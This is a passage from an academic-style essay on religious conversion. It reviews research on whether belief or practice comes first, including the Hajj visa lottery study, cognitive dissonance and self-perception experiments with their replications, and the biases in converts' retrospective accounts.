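In *Lord, Teach Us to Pray* (2013), Luhrmann, Howard Nusbaum and Ronald Thisted later tested whether practice changes experience. They randomly assigned Christians either to a month of prayer in which they vividly imagined scenes from the Gospels or to recorded lectures about the Gospels. The prayer group afterwards reported more vivid mental images and more unusual sensory experiences. Because the groups were assigned at random, differences in temperament are unlikely to explain the result. But the participants were already Christians, and the study does not show whether more vivid experiences lead people to believe in God.

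Daniel Winchester's *Embodying the Faith* (2008), a study of American converts to Islam, concerns moral outlook more than belief in the supernatural. Winchester argued that converts acquired much of their new outlook through ritual prayer, fasting and modest dress, rather than only using these practices to express values they already held. A convert who bows to the floor several times a day may learn what the religion means by humility in a way that she could not from a definition. But Winchester's subjects had already professed Islam when he studied them, so practice gave content and force to a commitment they had already made.

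In all these accounts, practice changes what a person notices, feels or understands, which gives the doctrine more to explain. The accounts do not depend on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of acting against one's attitudes) or self-perception (inferring one's attitudes from one's own behaviour).

### A lottery for pilgrims to Mecca

Malcolm X wrote from Mecca that the Hajj, the pilgrimage there, had forced him to rearrange much of his thinking. But he had broken with the Nation of Islam before he went, so his views may already have been changing. People who choose to make the Hajj differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effects of the journey with the reasons for making it.

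Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009), in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, avoided this problem by studying applicants to Pakistan's visa lottery. The government allocated 89 per cent of its 90,000 visas for the January 2006 pilgrimage by random draw. Five to eight months after the pilgrimage, the researchers surveyed 1,600 Sunni Muslim applicants, some successful and some not. Because the draw was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand, apart from small chance differences, so the researchers could use the result of the draw to estimate the effect of going.

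Pilgrims came back more observant. The Hajj raised regular prayer in the mosque by 26 per cent and almost doubled the likelihood of fasting when Islam does not require it. It also weakened some local customs and beliefs that are not part of Islam everywhere. The use of amulets fell by 8 per cent, and the South Asian belief that widows should have lower priority in marriage than unmarried women fell by 18 per cent.

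Attitudes to other people changed too. Pilgrims were 22 per cent more likely to call people of different religions equal and 11 per cent more likely to think that they could live in harmony. Few people in the sample would openly condemn Osama bin Laden's goals, but pilgrims were almost twice as likely to do so. The share who thought women spiritually better than men rose by six percentage points, an increase of over half.

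Other beliefs did not change. Pilgrims were no more likely to question unequal inheritance for men and women, which is part of Islamic doctrine, or to approve of a woman divorcing her husband. They also showed no gain in formal religious knowledge, so instruction is unlikely to explain the other results.

This is stronger causal evidence than any fieldwork on converts can provide, but on a narrower question. All the applicants were Muslims, and the typical applicant had saved for more than four years for the trip, which cost about $2,000 per person. The lottery could therefore show whether a religious experience changes what believers think and do, but not whether it leads people with no faith to believe.

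It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the rites. The draw assigned people to the whole journey, which for most included 40 days of worship in Mecca and Medina among Muslims from all over the world. Clingingsmith and colleagues think this contact probably explains most of the change. Pilgrims' opinions improved most for Indonesians, the foreigners they were most likely to see apart from Saudis, and some of the effects on tolerance tended to be larger for those who travelled in small parties and so mixed more widely. The survey also relied on what people said about themselves, and some pilgrims may have learned what a returned pilgrim ought to say, although the researchers found no sign of a major change in their social role at home.

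### Conversions that begin with belief

Some evidence suggests that belief starts earlier. For *Becoming believers*, a longitudinal study of conversion, a researcher attended all of a group's activities for 18 months, more than ten times as long as Balch spent with the UFO group. According to the study, most of the hard work towards conversion happens before a person has any formal contact with someone trying to convert them, and the group's roles, rituals, rhetoric and relationships then build commitment. If this is right, a researcher who begins observing when recruits arrive will miss the most important period and may overestimate the effect of practice. But a researcher at a group's activities cannot observe what people thought before they first attended, so the claim about that period presumably rests on someone's memory.

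Both orders may be common, but in different kinds of conversion. Lofland, who co-wrote the account of Miss Lee's group, later gave up the idea of a single sequence. In *Conversion motifs*, Lofland and Skonovd (1981) distinguish six kinds of conversion by features such as the amount of social pressure, the length of the process and whether belief or participation comes first.

| Kind | What happens | Social pressure | Duration | What comes first |
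|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | A person studies a doctrine privately, for instance through books or lectures | Low or none | Medium | Belief |
| Mystical | A sudden, overwhelming experience, often in solitude, convinces the person | Low or none | Short | Belief |
| Experimental | A curious person tries out the group's way of life to see whether it works | Low | Long | Participation |
| Affectional | Affection for members draws the person in | Medium | Long | Participation |
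| Revivalist | An emotional crowd sweeps the person along | High | Short | Participation |
| Coercive | Captors or a controlling group force the person to comply and confess | High | Long | Participation |

In two of the six kinds of conversion, the mystical and the intellectual, belief therefore comes before participation. The best-known mystical conversion is that of Paul, who by the biblical account was on his way to arrest Christians in Damascus when a vision of Jesus stopped him. He had no Christian friends and no habit of Christian worship. In an intellectual conversion, the person may become largely convinced before meeting a single member. Lofland and Skonovd thought this kind uncommon but saw that books and television were making it easier.

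The other four do not all support the same explanation. Miss Lee's converts mostly belong to the affectional kind and the UFO group's to the experimental kind, so participation came first in both groups, but with close friendships only in Miss Lee's. The list also doesn't show how many people convert in each way. Even if most converts were readers who had made up their minds in private, the list would still contain four kinds that begin with participation and two that begin with belief.

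Greil and Rudy add that several of these kinds could easily occur among converts to the same group. Hare Krishna temples, for example, draw visitors in with chanting and food, and De Backer's interviews suggest that most entrants began with practice. But by 1977 the movement had printed and distributed millions of copies of the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture at the centre of its teaching, and its booksellers often invited people to the temple's Sunday feast. Someone convinced by reading the book at home could have come to the feast already believing the doctrine, while another visitor came out of curiosity.

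## How acting can produce conviction

Someone who goes to a temple feast out of curiosity may, a year later, be chanting every morning and believe the doctrine behind the chant. Practice can change what people notice and feel, which could explain part of this shift. Psychologists have proposed several other ways that acting can lead to belief, and have tested some of them in randomized experiments.

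### Four routes from an act to a belief

Suppose a student hands out leaflets for a religious group to help his flatmate, who is a member. He thinks the message is probably false, but a year later he believes it. Psychologists could explain the change in at least four ways.

One explanation is dissonance reduction. The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel uncomfortable when they hold conflicting thoughts. The student thinks the message is false but knows he has been telling strangers it is true. He can't take the leaflets back, but he can ease the discomfort by changing his opinion. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* gives the example of Paul, who eats meat against his own values and might feel better if he decided that "ethical meat" does animals no real harm.

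Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people often have only a vague sense of their own attitudes and work them out from their behaviour, as an observer would. This process, called self-perception, involves no discomfort. The student notices that he has given up four Saturdays and concludes that he must care about the message.

Justification of effort is a form of dissonance reduction in which people justify to themselves a hardship they have accepted. If the student has stood in the rain while passers-by insulted him, he will not want to think he did it for a worthless group, so he comes to value the group more.

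Acting can produce conviction through ordinary learning, without rationalization. Handing out leaflets puts the student among believers, where he hears their arguments, sees how they live and picks up their views as he might from any new friends.

| Route | Belief should change most when | Belief should change little when |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance reduction | The act contradicts the person's opinion and they had little outside reason to do it | A large reward or an order explains the act |
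| Self-perception | The person's attitude is vague and nothing else seems to explain the act | The person has a clear opinion already, or can see the outside pressure |
| Justification of effort | Joining was costly and the group is disappointing | Joining was easy |
| Plain learning | The person spends much time with believers | The person acts alone, however willingly |

Several of these conditions often hold at once for a committed recruit, so fieldwork gives little help in separating the routes.

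### One dollar or twenty

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports a test of dissonance reduction on male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said the study was about expectations, and that the assistant who usually told the next person how enjoyable the tasks were had not turned up. He offered some students $1 and others $20 to stand in. They told a waiting young woman, who secretly worked for the experimenters, that the tasks were interesting and fun. A control group did the tasks without having to praise them to anyone.

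Afterwards an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group, so the students who were paid less to lie came closer to believing the lie. With 20 students in each group, the $1 average differed significantly from both of the others.

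Festinger's theory explains this by making total dissonance depend on the ratio D/(D + C), where D is the sum of everything that clashes with what the person said and C is the sum of everything that supports having said it, such as payment. To illustrate with invented numbers, if D is 4 and a $1 payment makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a $20 payment makes C equal to 12, the ratio falls to 0.25, and the student has much less reason to change his mind.

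Irving Janis and Bert King had already found that people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved towards that view more than people who only heard or read out such a speech. Janis and King thought the speakers had persuaded themselves by inventing arguments. To check whether the $1 students had argued harder, Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing how much each student had been paid. The $20 students scored slightly higher on all five measures, including how convincing they sounded.

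The experiment is weaker because the researchers excluded 11 of the original 71 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five were suspicious. The other six refused the job, told the woman the truth, or asked for her phone number so they could explain later. These six were probably among the students most certain that the tasks were dull. If the four of them in the $1 group had stayed in the analysis and rated the tasks at −3, the $1 average would have fallen from 1.35 to about 0.6.

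### Two small models

Two simple models show how dissonance reduction and self-perception could work. Both are illustrations with invented numbers.

In the dissonance model, a person has an attitude x towards a group on a scale from 0 to 10, and performs an act that would suit someone with attitude a. The person then adopts the new attitude x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

k(x′ − x)² + d(x′ − a)²

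The first term is the cost of abandoning the old attitude, and the second is the discomfort of a mismatch between attitude and act. The weights k and d say how much each one matters. Setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives

x′ = (kx + da)/(k + d),

a weighted average of the old attitude and the act. If x = 2, a = 8, k = 3 and d = 1, the attitude moves from 2 to 3.5. If the person repeats the act, now starting from 3.5, it moves to about 4.6, and after a third time to about 5.5. Each act closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A large reward would make the mismatch less uncomfortable, and with d at 0.2 the first act would move the attitude only to about 2.4.

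The steady drift continues only if the person treats each new attitude as the one to defend. If old friends kept reminding them of their original view, x would stay at 2, and their attitude would remain at 3.5 however often they repeated the act. This may be one reason ties to outsiders can hold back a conversion.

The model does not explain why the person first acts. In *Explaining Preferences from Behavior* (2018), the political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen developed formal models in which people choose an action that suits their existing preferences and then shift those preferences towards it. A voter might pick a party because of one issue and then move closer to its positions on others. They also applied this idea to people who come to sympathize with those they disagree with, and to ethnic or racial hostility that grows after acts of violence. On this account,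 a slight leaning could lead someone to act, and acting could turn the leaning into a conviction, so belief would come both before and after practice. The models show that this process is coherent, but they are not evidence that it is common.

In the self-perception model, a person is unsure whether they hold a certain value and puts the probability at 0.2. They then notice that they have gone on a march. They think that 90 per cent of people who hold the value would have gone, and 30 per cent of people who do not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they hold the value becomes

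(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18/0.42,

or about 0.43. But if pressure from outside would have made 90 per cent of both kinds of people go, marching tells them nothing about themselves, and the probability stays at 0.2.

A person can get this inference wrong by overlooking the pressure she was under. If she marched mainly to please her sister but thinks she went freely, she will raise her estimate to 0.43 when it should have stayed at 0.2. She may also count the same evidence twice. A second march would raise the probability to about 0.69 if it were independent of the first, but it adds no evidence if she went both times because of her sister.

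Both models fit the result of the $1 experiment. A payment of $20 makes the lie less uncomfortable and also less informative about what the student thinks. Bem made this point by describing the experiment to people who had not taken part. They guessed that a student paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than a student paid $20, although they had no dissonance of their own to reduce.

In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper looked for the discomfort that dissonance theory predicts. They gave people an inactive pill before asking them to write an essay against their own opinion, and told some of them that the pill would make them tense. These people changed their attitudes much less, apparently because they blamed the pill for their unease. In 1977, Russell Fazio, with Zanna and Cooper, proposed that self-perception theory applies when an act goes only a little beyond what a person already accepts,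 and dissonance theory when the act contradicts it. If so, self-perception should matter more than dissonance for spiritual seekers who join a group whose ideas they already find plausible. These studies were very small, with an average of 10 people per condition in the pill experiment and eight in Fazio's.

### Painful initiations

Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested justification of effort in 1959 with 63 college women who had volunteered for a discussion group on sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others read much milder words, and a control group read nothing. All the women then listened to what they thought was a live discussion by the group. It was a recording that the researchers had made as dull as they could. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion and the speakers higher than the other women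 did.

In 1966, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson used electric shocks to rule out another explanation, that the obscene passages had led these women to expect more interesting meetings later. Severe shocks made people like a boring group more when the shocks were a test for entry, but not when they were unrelated to joining.

In both experiments the unpleasant part was short, and nobody had to live with the group afterwards. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a recent commentary on dissonance research, looks for evidence in military conscription and fraternity hazing, which involve much more hardship. Conscription is useful to researchers if the authorities choose conscripts in a way unrelated to their opinions. But conscripts do not choose to serve, and in the usual version of dissonance theory, people mainly justify hardship they have freely accepted.

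High costs can also keep people in a group without making them believe, as they did with some of Balch's UFO recruits.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In the experiments described so far, people had actually done what they were later asked to explain. Researchers in Sweden instead secretly switch a person's choice or answer, then ask for the reasons behind it. Many people don't notice the switch and defend a choice or answer they never gave, which the researchers call choice blindness.

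Thomas Strandberg and colleagues used the method in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and covertly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. One group only had to confirm the answers, while another also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When the researchers asked about the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result.

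These results are good evidence for something like self-perception. The participants had only a false record of their own opinion, and they treated it as evidence of what they thought. They had no obvious reason to feel dissonance, since a person who accepts the switched answer as her own sees no conflict between it and her opinion. But the shift was larger among those who gave arguments, which suggests that people also persuade themselves by thinking of reasons, as Janis and King had proposed.

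The people who missed a change may have held weak opinions on that issue, and some may have repeated the answer a week later because they remembered it. Converts usually change their minds about matters more important to them than a survey item, and the change lasts much longer than a week.

### A replication in 39 laboratories

After 1959, psychologists mostly varied the person's freedom to refuse instead of the payment. In the standard experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion. The researchers remind some of them that they are free to decline and instruct the others to write. Dissonance theorists expect more attitude change among those who felt free to decline, because they cannot blame the essay on an order.

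Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study that had reported a very large effect with 10 people in each condition. Two groups had up to five minutes to list arguments for raising their university's tuition fees, and one of these groups was free to refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. After exclusions, the main comparison of attitudes used 3,822 students.

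| Measure (average) | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Instructed, argued for the policy | Free to refuse, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt freedom to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

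Students in the free group felt freer than those in the instructed group, but their attitudes did not differ measurably. The standardized difference in attitudes was −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any effect of choice under these conditions must be tiny.

Students who had argued for the policy ended up supporting it more than students who had written a neutral essay. Their support rose by about one point, but support also rose by about half a point in the neutral group, so arguing for the policy accounts for only about half of the increase. Most of the students still firmly opposed the policy. They gave their opinion immediately after writing, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

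Arguing for the unpopular policy made students feel more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who argued freely for the policy, the more conflicted students supported it less, which is probably the opposite of what would have happened if discomfort had caused the change in attitude. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they did not design the study to test the role of emotion, and because theorists disagree about whether discomfort should persist after an attitude changes.

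Several psychologists published replies, which *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) describes and answers. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the instructed students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, which would explain why the two groups changed equally. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed more.

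The first of these replies has some merit, since an experiment on freedom needs a group that feels unfree. But Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which researchers had interpreted their results as supporting the theory, although the instructed group had felt even freer. The correlation in the reanalysis may also have arisen because students who strongly opposed higher fees felt less free when they had to argue for them and were harder to persuade.

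Sleegers and colleagues claim only to have cast doubt on one popular way of testing dissonance theory, not to have disproved the theory. Their review of earlier studies weakens the evidence from this method almost as much as their replication does. The 104 studies they reviewed averaged fewer than 17 people per condition. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology would take about 86 per condition, and none of the studies had that many. Researchers who run many small studies and publish mainly the successful ones can produce a large literature on an effect that is weak or doesn't exist.

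### The prophecy that failed

Dissonance theory also owes much of its fame to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a religious group that followed Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. Early that morning Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, her followers had shown little interest in winning recruits before that night, but afterwards they eagerly sought publicity for their beliefs.

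The story seemed to show that people who have sacrificed enough for a belief will hold on to it, and even promote it, after events have refuted it. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings, said that night that he had "cut every bridge" and "can't afford to doubt". The people in the story already believed, so it does not show that acting creates a belief.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes and with magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954, Laughead sent a warning to more than 50 editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them published it, but a magazine printed it in September and another letter from him in October. In April and May, Martin reported messages from aliens who told her to spread the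 news. The researchers' notes also describe members working hard to convince five visiting teenagers that they were among the elect.

Some of Kelly's evidence is less clear. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", but the aliens had already missed one promised pickup by then, so a defender of the book could call this an early response to disappointment. The letters and messages from the spring to the autumn can't be explained that way. Kelly also points out that the book treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman of cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of a period with little recruiting. But it presents the hour and a half she spent with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of vigorous recruiting.

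The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Members regarded Riecken as an important spiritual figure, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his own faith, Laughead made his speech about not being able to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin then brightened and wrote the message about the light. The speech and the message are therefore poor evidence of what the group would have done by itself.

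According to Kelly, Martin recanted, and the group broke up and stopped recruiting. He also lists later studies that did not find the predicted increase in recruiting, including studies of an apocalyptic Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), argued that such groups usually survive a failed prophecy and may even grow stronger. Kelly replies that of the five survivors Melton cited, two collapsed at once, one lost many members and the fate of another is unknown. Groups that still exist are also easier to study, so scholars are likely to overestimate how many survive.

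### Which routes survive

The popular version of dissonance reduction, in which people change their minds because they freely chose to contradict themselves, has lost much of its support. Festinger's broader idea, that inconsistency itself causes the change, fits the small effect of writing the essay, but the results on discomfort count against it. A simpler explanation is that the students who argued for higher fees had spent several minutes thinking of reasons for them, while those who wrote neutral essays had not.

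The replication is also evidence against self-perception theory, which predicts that choice should matter. A student who has followed an instruction should learn less about her own opinion than one who could have refused, just as outside pressure leaves the probability at 0.2 in the Bayesian model. If the instructed students did not feel especially constrained, however, the result is only weak evidence against both theories. The choice-blindness experiments still support self-perception, at least for opinions that people do not hold firmly.

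The replication did not test justification of effort, which remains plausible. However, most of the laboratory evidence for it comes from the same period as the small studies that Sleegers and colleagues criticize, and *When Prophecy Fails* can no longer be used as a vivid example of it.

People seem to persuade themselves by arguing for a view, though the effect was small in the replication. This resembles ordinary learning, except that the learner comes up with the arguments. Religious and political groups often ask new members to speak at meetings or recruit strangers, and each time the member has to think of reasons for the doctrine. Many such small shifts could add up, but neither experiment followed people long enough to find out.

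The most plausible explanation is that people learn from those around them, since this requires neither discomfort nor choice. The lottery for pilgrims to Mecca gives this explanation some support, because contact with Muslims from other countries probably explains much of the change in pilgrims' views. If such learning is the main route to conviction, practice matters to converts largely because it keeps them among believers, and someone who spent as much time with the group without joining its rituals should change nearly as much.

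### Whether invented reasons can be useful

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman defines rationalization as performing an act and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable. People often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires as their own. Cushman asks why the mind would work this way and argues that rationalization can be useful, whereas most psychologists have treated it as a kind of self-deception.

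His answer starts from the fact that people often follow habits, instincts and social norms without reasoning first. These can contain useful information, because people tend to form habits that have brought good results, and norms may last because they work. But a habit only prompts a person to act in a familiar situation, without giving them a reason, so they cannot use the information in it to make a plan. By asking what would have made the act sensible, they turn some of that information into explicit beliefs and goals, which they can use in new situations.

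Suppose a woman always walks home by the longer of two streets. She formed the habit after unpleasant encounters on the shorter street, but has since forgotten them. When a friend asks why she goes that way, she says the longer street is safer. That belief played no part in her choice of street, so it is false as an explanation. But the longer street really is safer, and she can now use that belief to advise a visitor or decide where to rent a flat. This is why Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction".

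The inference resembles the Bayesian model of self-perception, since both work backwards from an act to a motive. But in Bem's theory the person is trying to discover an attitude they may already have, while in Cushman's they may be making up a new belief or goal. If Cushman is right, people can form habits first and then adopt a goal that makes sense of them, and that goal may then guide what they do next.

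In a reply published with the article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that Cushman focuses on an atypical kind of rationalization. They argue that people more often start with a conclusion they favour for bad reasons and then look for arguments to support it, and that this does more harm than his account suggests. In another reply, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare and that people commonly reason about what they do. If people often reason before acting, they have fewer unexplained habits to rationalize.

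Jake Quilty-Dunn accepts that rationalization is useful but disagrees about its purpose. He argues that dissonance reduction keeps people motivated by protecting their good opinion of themselves, rather than extracting information from their habits. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues emphasize social identity, arguing that people also rationalize to defend their groups. In either case, people might adopt a belief because it comforts them or shows loyalty to their group, whether or not it is true.

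Cushman's argument works best when a person's habit has been shaped by its results for that person, as the woman's route home was. A convert, however, has usually copied the group's practices from other members. If he has chanted for six months and says that chanting calms him, he may well have drawn a true belief from his own experience. But if he says that he chants because the world will end soon, his habit is no evidence for that. The practice may have lasted because it helps the group keep its members, and he would have the same habit whether or not the prophecy was true.

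## How converts retell the past, and how the order can be measured

A convert who makes up reasons for a habit may also make up reasons for having joined. Much of the evidence on conversion consists of retrospective accounts of how and why people joined. By the time they give these accounts, they have usually learned the group's doctrine, and with it a way of explaining their own lives. They can be honest and still be wrong about the order in which they made friends in the group, took up its practices and came to believe its doctrine.

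### Discovering old problems

In the 504 Nichiren Shoshu testimonies that Snow and Phillips sampled, members recalled an average of 3.1 personal problems from before their conversion. Sixty-nine per cent mentioned a "spiritual" problem, such as having no purpose in life, and 52 per cent mentioned a problem of character, such as drinking or a bad temper. At face value, these figures support Lofland and Stark's claim that converts are under strain before they convert.

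But the categories came from the movement, whose members used them when recruiting and giving testimony. Newcomers would have learned from other members which kinds of problem to look for in their own past. Some said they had noticed nothing wrong at the time. One man said he became aware of his problems only once they were solved. Another said he had considered himself a saint, but soon after he started chanting he discovered "what a rotten person I was".

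Perhaps these converts had always been unhappy and chanting helped them see it. Or they may have learned to describe an ordinary life as miserable, which is the explanation Snow and Phillips prefer. They point out that many Americans who never joined anything also reported problems. In a 1957 survey, about 41 per cent described marital problems and 19 per cent had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Either way, the converts cannot have joined to solve problems they did not know they had.

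Lofland and Stark's "turning point" is open to the same doubt. In the 330 testimonies with enough information, 72 per cent of members mentioned an event such as a divorce or the loss of a job, but they seldom called it a turning point. They generally used that term for the moment they came to feel at one with the movement, usually well after they had joined. A nurse said hers was a convention in San Diego. A young shop worker chose the moment at the same convention when the movement's president, sitting five seats away, waved and made a V sign at her. Both women said they had practised for some time before they felt wholehearted conviction.

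### The convert's way of speaking

During his fieldwork in Nichiren Shoshu, Snow noticed that some members talked quite differently from others, and he and Machalek used this difference to define the convert. In their account, converts describe their old life as a mistake, trace everything that happens to a single kind of cause, refuse to compare their faith with any other, and act as converts in every situation. One tennis player who hoped for a national ranking said that tennis used to seem pointless, but that at the last two tournaments it had felt like playing for world peace.

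A new recruit remarked that the movement's recruiting was just like what Hare Krishna and the "Jesus people" did in the streets. A member who had belonged for several years objected that their own recruiting was an act of mercy, whereas proselytizing meant putting pressure on people. The recruit was already taking part but did not yet talk like a convert.

The habit of tracing everything to one cause can directly change a person's account of joining. Several Nichiren Shoshu members said they used to blame their parents, school or society for their troubles, and had learned through chanting to blame themselves. Political movements tend to encourage the opposite. Snow and Machalek cite a 1967 study of farmers in the American Midwest, in which members of a protest organization blamed themselves less than other farmers did and blamed the marketing system more. (The study compared members with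 non-members, so some may have blamed the system before they joined.)

Suppose a man loses his job and joins a group a month later. If it is a Buddhist movement, he may later say he was irresponsible and needed to change. If it is a socialist party, he may say he had seen how the economy treats workers. The events are the same, but in each story he seems to have joined because of a different belief, which he may have learned only after joining.

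Snow and Machalek argue that everyone reinterprets the past in the light of new experience, and that conversion makes this process much stronger. They do not accuse converts of lying, but a study that relies only on converts' accounts faces a "peculiar paradox", because the conversion being studied has also altered the evidence.

However, their test does not show when belief begins. Recruits to the UFO group Balch studied used its stock phrases on their first day, though many had doubts. Refusing to compare one's faith with others is subtler than repeating stock phrases, but a member could also learn to do this without being convinced.

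### Whether the stages come from the story

McKinnon takes the problem further using the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's work on how stories give order to time. A story needs something to go wrong at the beginning and an ending that resolves it. People telling their own story already know the ending, and they choose earlier events that lead up to it. The same person would choose different episodes when applying for a job than when petitioning for divorce.

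Lofland and Stark's conditions fit this pattern closely. The future convert is troubled, searches for a religious answer, reaches a turning point and then finds resolution in the new faith. McKinnon suspects that Lofland and Stark partly mistook the plot of their converts' stories for the stages of conversion. The converts need not have invented anything, since almost everyone has had frustrations that could begin such a story.

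The resemblance means that converts' stories give little support to the stages, because converts would probably tell such stories whether or not the stages were true. It does not prove the stages false, since someone who really was unhappy, looked for help and found it in a religion would tell a similar story. The argument is weaker against affective bonds. McKinnon accepts that research has largely confirmed that most converts knew someone in the group beforehand. Other people can often confirm a friendship, and Lofland and Stark watched some friendships form.

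McKinnon answers the paradox by studying the stories as stories, asking who tells them and to whom. Converts who tell their story in the accepted way show that they are competent members, strengthen their new identity, and invite listeners to follow the same path. Researchers can compare groups to see which parts of the story members have learned from each other. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, describe a slow recognition of the truth in which their organization, the Watchtower Society, is the main character. Neo-pagans often say they were "always this way", though most used to be active in other religions.

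### Which way the stories err

Committed members have good reason to remember a search for truth, because "I looked everywhere and found the answer here" gives a listener a reason to join and "I joined because my flatmate did" does not. Their stories should therefore tend to place belief earlier than it came. But this tendency depends largely on what the group teaches. Nichiren Shoshu and Hare Krishna both promise results from chanting, so their members may be just as ready to say that practice came first.

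Former members often have the opposite incentive. A woman who says friends drew her in does not have to explain why she once believed something she now finds absurd. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that many other people also benefit when the blame falls on a group's techniques. Community leaders can say the group seduced the young away from traditional values, and rival religious leaders can use the charge against a competitor. Only the group's members, who usually have little political power, take the blame. Defendants in terrorism trials have an even stronger reason to say they merely followed a brother or a friend, because this may make them seem less dangerous and reduce their sentence.

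Some people go against these tendencies. Arthur Koestler converted to communism in 1931 and had left it by the time he described his conversion, yet he credited books. He wrote that after he read Feuerbach and Lenin, everything fell into a pattern like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

An invented example shows how large the effect of these biases could be. Suppose a group had 200 recruits, and 100 stayed and 100 left. In each hundred, 50 believed the doctrine before they had a friend in the group, and 50 made a friend first. Later, 20 of the stayers who made a friend first say they were searching for the truth, and 20 of the leavers who believed first say they only followed friends. Belief then comes first in 70 per cent of the stayers' stories and 30 per cent of the leavers', although it actually came first for half of each.

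A researcher who interviewed both groups and took the average would get the correct figure of 50 per cent, but only because the two errors happen to be the same size. Stayers and leavers may also have joined in different ways. For instance, someone who joined for a friend's sake may leave when the friend does.

Greil and Rudy suggest trusting the events that converts remember more than the motives or feelings they remember. If a woman says that she met the group soon after moving to San Francisco, during a time of great tension, they would give more weight to the move. Other people can confirm when she moved, but the tension may be part of her new view of her life. At Crusade House, the fundamentalist group, only residents who felt that joining had drastically changed them reported high tension. Greil and Rudy note that tension may have made the change possible, or that people who felt drastically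 changed may have remembered more tension.

The advice is sensible, but it helps more with ties and practice than with belief. A first meeting, a friendship or a move into a shared house often has a date and witnesses, which a belief usually lacks. Letters, diaries and records of what someone read can help. Elmer's subscriptions to magazines about flying saucers and the occult are good evidence of his general outlook before he met Miss Lee, but they do not show when he accepted her doctrine.

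### Following people as they join

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording what people do and believe before anyone knows who will join. The several methods for doing this differ in how much they show about order and about cause.

| Design | What it can show about order | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Converts' own stories | The order of events that others can confirm, but seldom when belief began | Very little, especially without a comparison group |
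| Fieldwork during joining | The order of friendships, practice and stated belief after first contact | Little, because the researcher follows few people |
| Following everyone at a workshop | What people believed and felt before they joined or left | Which differences go with joining, but not whether they produce it |
| Panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly | Whether ties or beliefs changed first, if the surveys are close enough together | More than the designs above, though unmeasured differences remain |
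| Random assignment | Little about the usual order, because the experimenter sets it | Whether the assigned tie or practice changes belief in the people studied |

A researcher attended a spiritualist association's activities for 18 months and followed five newcomers, who met weekly and knew about the study. They had to try "channelling", or speaking on behalf of spirits, while some of them still doubted that any spirits were present. After one session a woman admitted that no spirit had spoken through her and asked whether any of it was real. The researcher and a colleague concluded that practice had come before belief, contrary to what their initial model had led them to expect. But the two people they counted as converts had started with beliefs closer to the association's than the others had. A compatible outlook therefore seems to have come first, followed by practice and then by belief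 in the specific doctrine.

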